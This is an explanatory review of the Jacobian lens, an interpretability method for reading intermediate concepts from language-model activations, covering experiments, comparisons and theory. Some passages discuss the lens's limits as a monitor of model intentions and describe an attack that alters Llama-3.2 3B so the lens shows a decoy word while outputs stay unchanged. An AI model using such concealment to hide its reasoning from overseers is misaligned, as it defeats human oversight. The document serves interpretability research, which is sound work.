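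Computing J takes one backward pass per prompt for each entry of the final vector. With 4,096 entries and 1,000 prompts, that is about 4 million passes, but J only has to be computed once per model.

For example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered 8. At the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

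### Why average over unrelated text?

A Jacobian from one prompt reflects both what a vector generally disposes the model to say and how the model is using the vector in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over many contexts to isolate the general disposition.

Suppose strengthening a "France" direction raises the score of "France" by 2 in every context. It also raises "Paris" by 3, but only in questions about capitals, and "French" by 3, but only in questions about languages. If each kind of question makes up a tenth of the corpus, the average effects are 2 for "France" and 0.3 for each of the others. The averaged Jacobian therefore ranks "France" first, even though the Jacobian from a question about capitals would rank "Paris" first.

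J is averaged over the whole corpus and is the same for every input, so it is no longer a local linear model. SmoothGrad, by contrast, averages gradients in a neighbourhood centred on the input being explained. The lens gives two prompts different word lists only because their hidden vectors differ. It can suggest what a vector contains, but a Jacobian computed on the prompt itself is the better guide to how a small change would affect that prompt's output.

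The lens has no constant term, unlike the map of Hernandez and colleagues. This omission matters little when comparing two vectors, because the constant would shift their scores in roughly the same way. It matters more when predicting the next word, because common words need high scores in every context.

### Comparison with other lenses

The logit lens, an older method, applies the model's last steps directly to a middle-layer vector, which amounts to using the identity matrix as J. The tuned lens trains a matrix and a constant for each layer to match the model's final prediction.

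Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that require an unstated intermediate word, such as the result of the first step in a calculation. They scored each lens by how highly it ranked that word. The Jacobian lens scored best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and word associations, and larger for arithmetic, rhymes, misspellings and text in other languages. The tuned lens came last because it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate word. On a question with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", it showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

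The tuned lens predicted the model's next token best and the Jacobian lens predicted it worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. In the early layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its constant term, which does not depend on the input. Gurnee and colleagues consider the Jacobian lens's poor prediction desirable because they want to see intermediate steps. That is reasonable, but the poor prediction also means that the lens's matrix is a poor replacement for the rest of the network. In roughly the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens's word lists are mostly noise.

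### Swapping one word for another

To test whether the model uses what the lens finds, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the hidden vector lay along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts at every token position. The model's answer then changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, replacing each intermediate word with a random one of the same kind. The answer implied by the new word became the model's top prediction in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The same swap worked much less often with vectors from the other two lenses.

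The "spider" vector might work only because it already contains some of the answer "8". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate words took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model forms the intermediate word first and then uses it.

A single swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 question types, covering countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. They worked best for countries and worst for number words, whose lens vectors were only weakly present before the swap.

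A harder test starts from a direction found without the lens. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied the same intermediate concept, and subtracted the average over all concepts. They then split the resulting direction into a sum of 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The sum accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the direction's variance.

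| What they swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| The part made of 25 lens vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 6% |

The lens part was a small share of the direction but had most of the effect, and the rest worked mainly by changing the lens part at later layers. This is strong evidence that the lens identifies directions the model uses. It does not show that J predicts the size of their effects, because the real network computes the answer after each swap.

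### Words that play no part in the task

A word can appear in the lens without affecting what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages in various languages, with four kinds of task. For one Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden vectors. The model then said French when asked to name the language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still tell that someone had inserted a French sentence. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks.

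Conversely, when the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no character counts appeared in the lens. The counts did appear when the researchers asked the model for them, and changing them changed its answer.

So the lens can show a word the model isn't using and miss information the model has. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't consider it sufficient for monitoring a model's intentions. A well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the directions the lens reads.

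### Changing the recipe

Most variations on the average made little difference. Gurnee and colleagues tried medians instead of means. They also tried ending the Jacobian one layer early, which slightly improved the word lists and became their default for Sonnet 4.5. Holding the attention weights fixed, as Golden does, sometimes gave directions with larger causal effects. Averaging over ten prompts was enough to beat both other lenses, and using up to 1,000 brought modest gains.

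Including later positions seems to matter more. A reviewer invited by Anthropic noted that versions limited to each token's own position scored only slightly better than the logit lens. This fits the idea that a concept often affects what the model says several words later. For example, a model that has just read "Michael Jordan" may already represent basketball, even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word.

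### Slopes and correlations

Averaged slopes can find intermediate words that a trained linear map misses because the Jacobian measures only the effect of changing the hidden vector. A trained map can also use the vector to predict what the rest of the text and the later layers will contribute. Suppose an output is y = x + 2z, where x is a feature at one position and z is a feature elsewhere in the text that usually equals x. The slope of y with respect to x is 1, because changing x alone leaves z unchanged. A regression of y on x gives about 3, because its coefficient also includes the effect of z.

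If hidden vectors were Gaussian and the output depended on nothing else, Stein's lemma would make the averaged Jacobian equal to the coefficients of a linear regression of the output on the hidden vector. Yan and colleagues have analysed the Jacobian lens this way. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) that hidden vectors are far from Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

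The lemma still suggested a useful extension. The Jacobian lens has a vector only for single tokens, so a longer word such as "photosynthesis" shows up as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a template lens for about 12,700 common words:

1. Have Claude write short passages that stop just before the word would appear.
2. Average the model's hidden vectors at the ends of these passages.
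3. Subtract the average over all words, and multiply by the inverse of the covariance matrix.

This is nearly the same formula as C-LIME's. The template lens did about as well as the Jacobian lens for single-token concepts and much better for longer ones. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers, which is expected of a method based on correlations.

### What survives the averaging

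An average of many matrices may not resemble any of them. For example, averaging the identity with a 90-degree rotation gives a map that shrinks every vector by 29%, though neither matrix changes a vector's length. Ostrow and colleagues found that in four open language models, the averaged Jacobian stretches its main directions by different amounts than the Jacobians of individual prompts do.

To describe what the average keeps, they take a direction v and define three quantities:

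- The magnitude a is the average size of the effect on the final vectors, over all contexts and all distances ahead in the text.
- The lag coherence ρ₁ is the share of that size that remains after averaging over distances within each context.
- The context coherence ρ₂ is the share of what is left that remains after averaging over contexts too.

The strength of the direction in the lens is their product:

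‖Jv‖ = a · ρ₁ · ρ₂

A direction with magnitude 3 that keeps half its size at each of two stages has a final strength of 0.75. A weaker direction with magnitude 1 and perfectly steady effects keeps a strength of 1, so it counts for more. The lens therefore favours information such as a document's topic, which affects many later words in the same way. It tends to lose information whose effect changes from word to word, such as parts of speech, because opposite effects cancel, as the slopes of x² on either side of zero do. Instructions that change how the model uses a concept reduce context coherence.

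The formula does not include how much the hidden vectors vary along a direction. This is consistent with what Gurnee and colleagues found: about 25 lens vectors, the number typically active at once, never explain more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

On new text, the leading directions of J had larger and more coherent effects than random ones. This is partly by construction, since the leading directions are those with the largest product. Ostrow and colleagues ran a better test by training two-layer transformers on artificial sequences generated by three hidden variables, for which they could calculate the best possible predictions. They varied how long each variable persisted, how fast it rotated through its states, or how consistently the tokens revealed it. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order with few exceptions, although the results for context coherence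 were noisier.

Ostrow and colleagues also propose weighting the distances by a wave before averaging, so that effects alternating at the wave's frequency add up instead of cancelling. In the artificial task, this picked out the faster-changing variables. For the language models, they fitted the ordinary lens with only one dataset, one layer and one range of distances, so those results are less general.

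### Directions that ordinary text never takes

The hidden vectors that a model produces from text occupy only a small, curved surface within the space available to them. In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) split each Jacobian into a part for changes along this surface and a part for changes that leave it. They expected the first part to account for most of the lens's success.

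They found the opposite in three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, where a lens built only from the on-surface parts did substantially worse than the full lens. In the middle and later layers, the on-surface Jacobians cancelled more when averaged, although individually they were not unusually small. But cancellation can't be the whole explanation, because the lens normalises its output and shrinking every direction equally would leave the ranking of words unchanged. Averaging must weaken some useful directions more than others.

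The lens therefore depends on how the network responds to vectors that it doesn't normally produce, and the network's outputs on ordinary text don't determine those responses. In the earlier example of two inputs that are always equal, functions with gradients (5, −4) and (1, 0) give the same output on all real data. Mackey and colleagues prove more generally that, without changing a function's outputs on the surface, one can add to its averaged Jacobian any matrix that maps to zero every direction that lies along the surface at all points. The theorem covers smooth functions and does not guarantee that every such change is possible in a given network.

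To try it on a real network, they added a small trained component to Llama-3.2 3B and gave it a sentence about fruit flies liking a banana. The modified model's most likely continuation was the same as the original's, and its probabilities were almost unchanged. But in the lens, "banana" fell to rank 83 and the unrelated word "toaster" rose to first place. Dombrowski and colleagues had manipulated explanations by changing the input, whereas this attack changed the network. A word list that looks harmless therefore can't rule out deliberate concealment, but the attack targeted a single sentence, so it is no reason to think that ordinary word lists are wrong.

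### The error in a single layer

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* measures the accuracy of 46 randomly chosen single-layer Jacobians. The researchers scaled the previous layer's contribution up or down and compared the next layer's actual response with the one its Jacobian predicted. When the contribution changed by less than 10%, the error was about 5% of the actual response.

This figure does not apply to larger changes. If the error comes from curvature, it grows in proportion to the size of the change, so an error of 5% for a change of a tenth of the contribution would become 50% for removing all of it. The true error could be larger or smaller. The researchers also tested only one direction per case, and they took each Jacobian from the token they tested it on. The Jacobian lens instead uses an average from other texts and spans many layers, where errors may add up or cancel.

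The same work suggests one reason a Jacobian might improve on the logit lens. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. For some directions, a layer responds to an increase of 1 by adding about −1, roughly cancelling it. The logit lens would still count the content that the layer is about to erase, whereas the Jacobian lens would discount it if the layer erases it consistently across contexts.

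### Tests on GPT-2 and Qwen

The Jacobian lens did badly on GPT-2, a 2019 model family and one of the two without this pattern. An independent test checked how highly each lens ranked the model's own next word on 60 prompts. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. In the small model's early layers, the Jacobian lens typically ranked that word in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it in the top 43. Averaging over 150 text sequences instead of 30 didn't change the outcome. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence helped the Jacobian lens a great deal, but not enough to beat the logit lens.

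Most of this agrees with the results on Claude, where the Jacobian lens was also the worst at predicting the next word. The stronger evidence against the lens is that it also did worse at predicting the words one to five positions further on, even though it averages over effects on later words. But predicting exact words is different from finding an intermediate concept, and the test did not include swaps. The test gives good reason to doubt that the lens improves on the logit lens in every model, but it doesn't refute the causal evidence from Claude.

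The test also showed that a ranking score can be misleading. Keeping only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries made the Jacobian lens win at seven of the 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, this version ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them generic filler, and it scored well because such tokens are common.

Results on a newer model were more favourable. The invited reviewer and two collaborators reproduced several of the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts to compute the average. On some questions, however, swapping the intermediate word worked about as well as swapping the answer, so the order of the steps was less clear than in Claude. The reviewer found the swaps in multi-step questions convincing, but expected the lens to miss some concepts and give false positives for others. He recommended it more for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour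 than for confirming them.

A separate test on Qwen2.5-7B supports that caution. It used the lens to detect when the model was silently following hints. The detector scored 0.746 on new examples, while a simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance.
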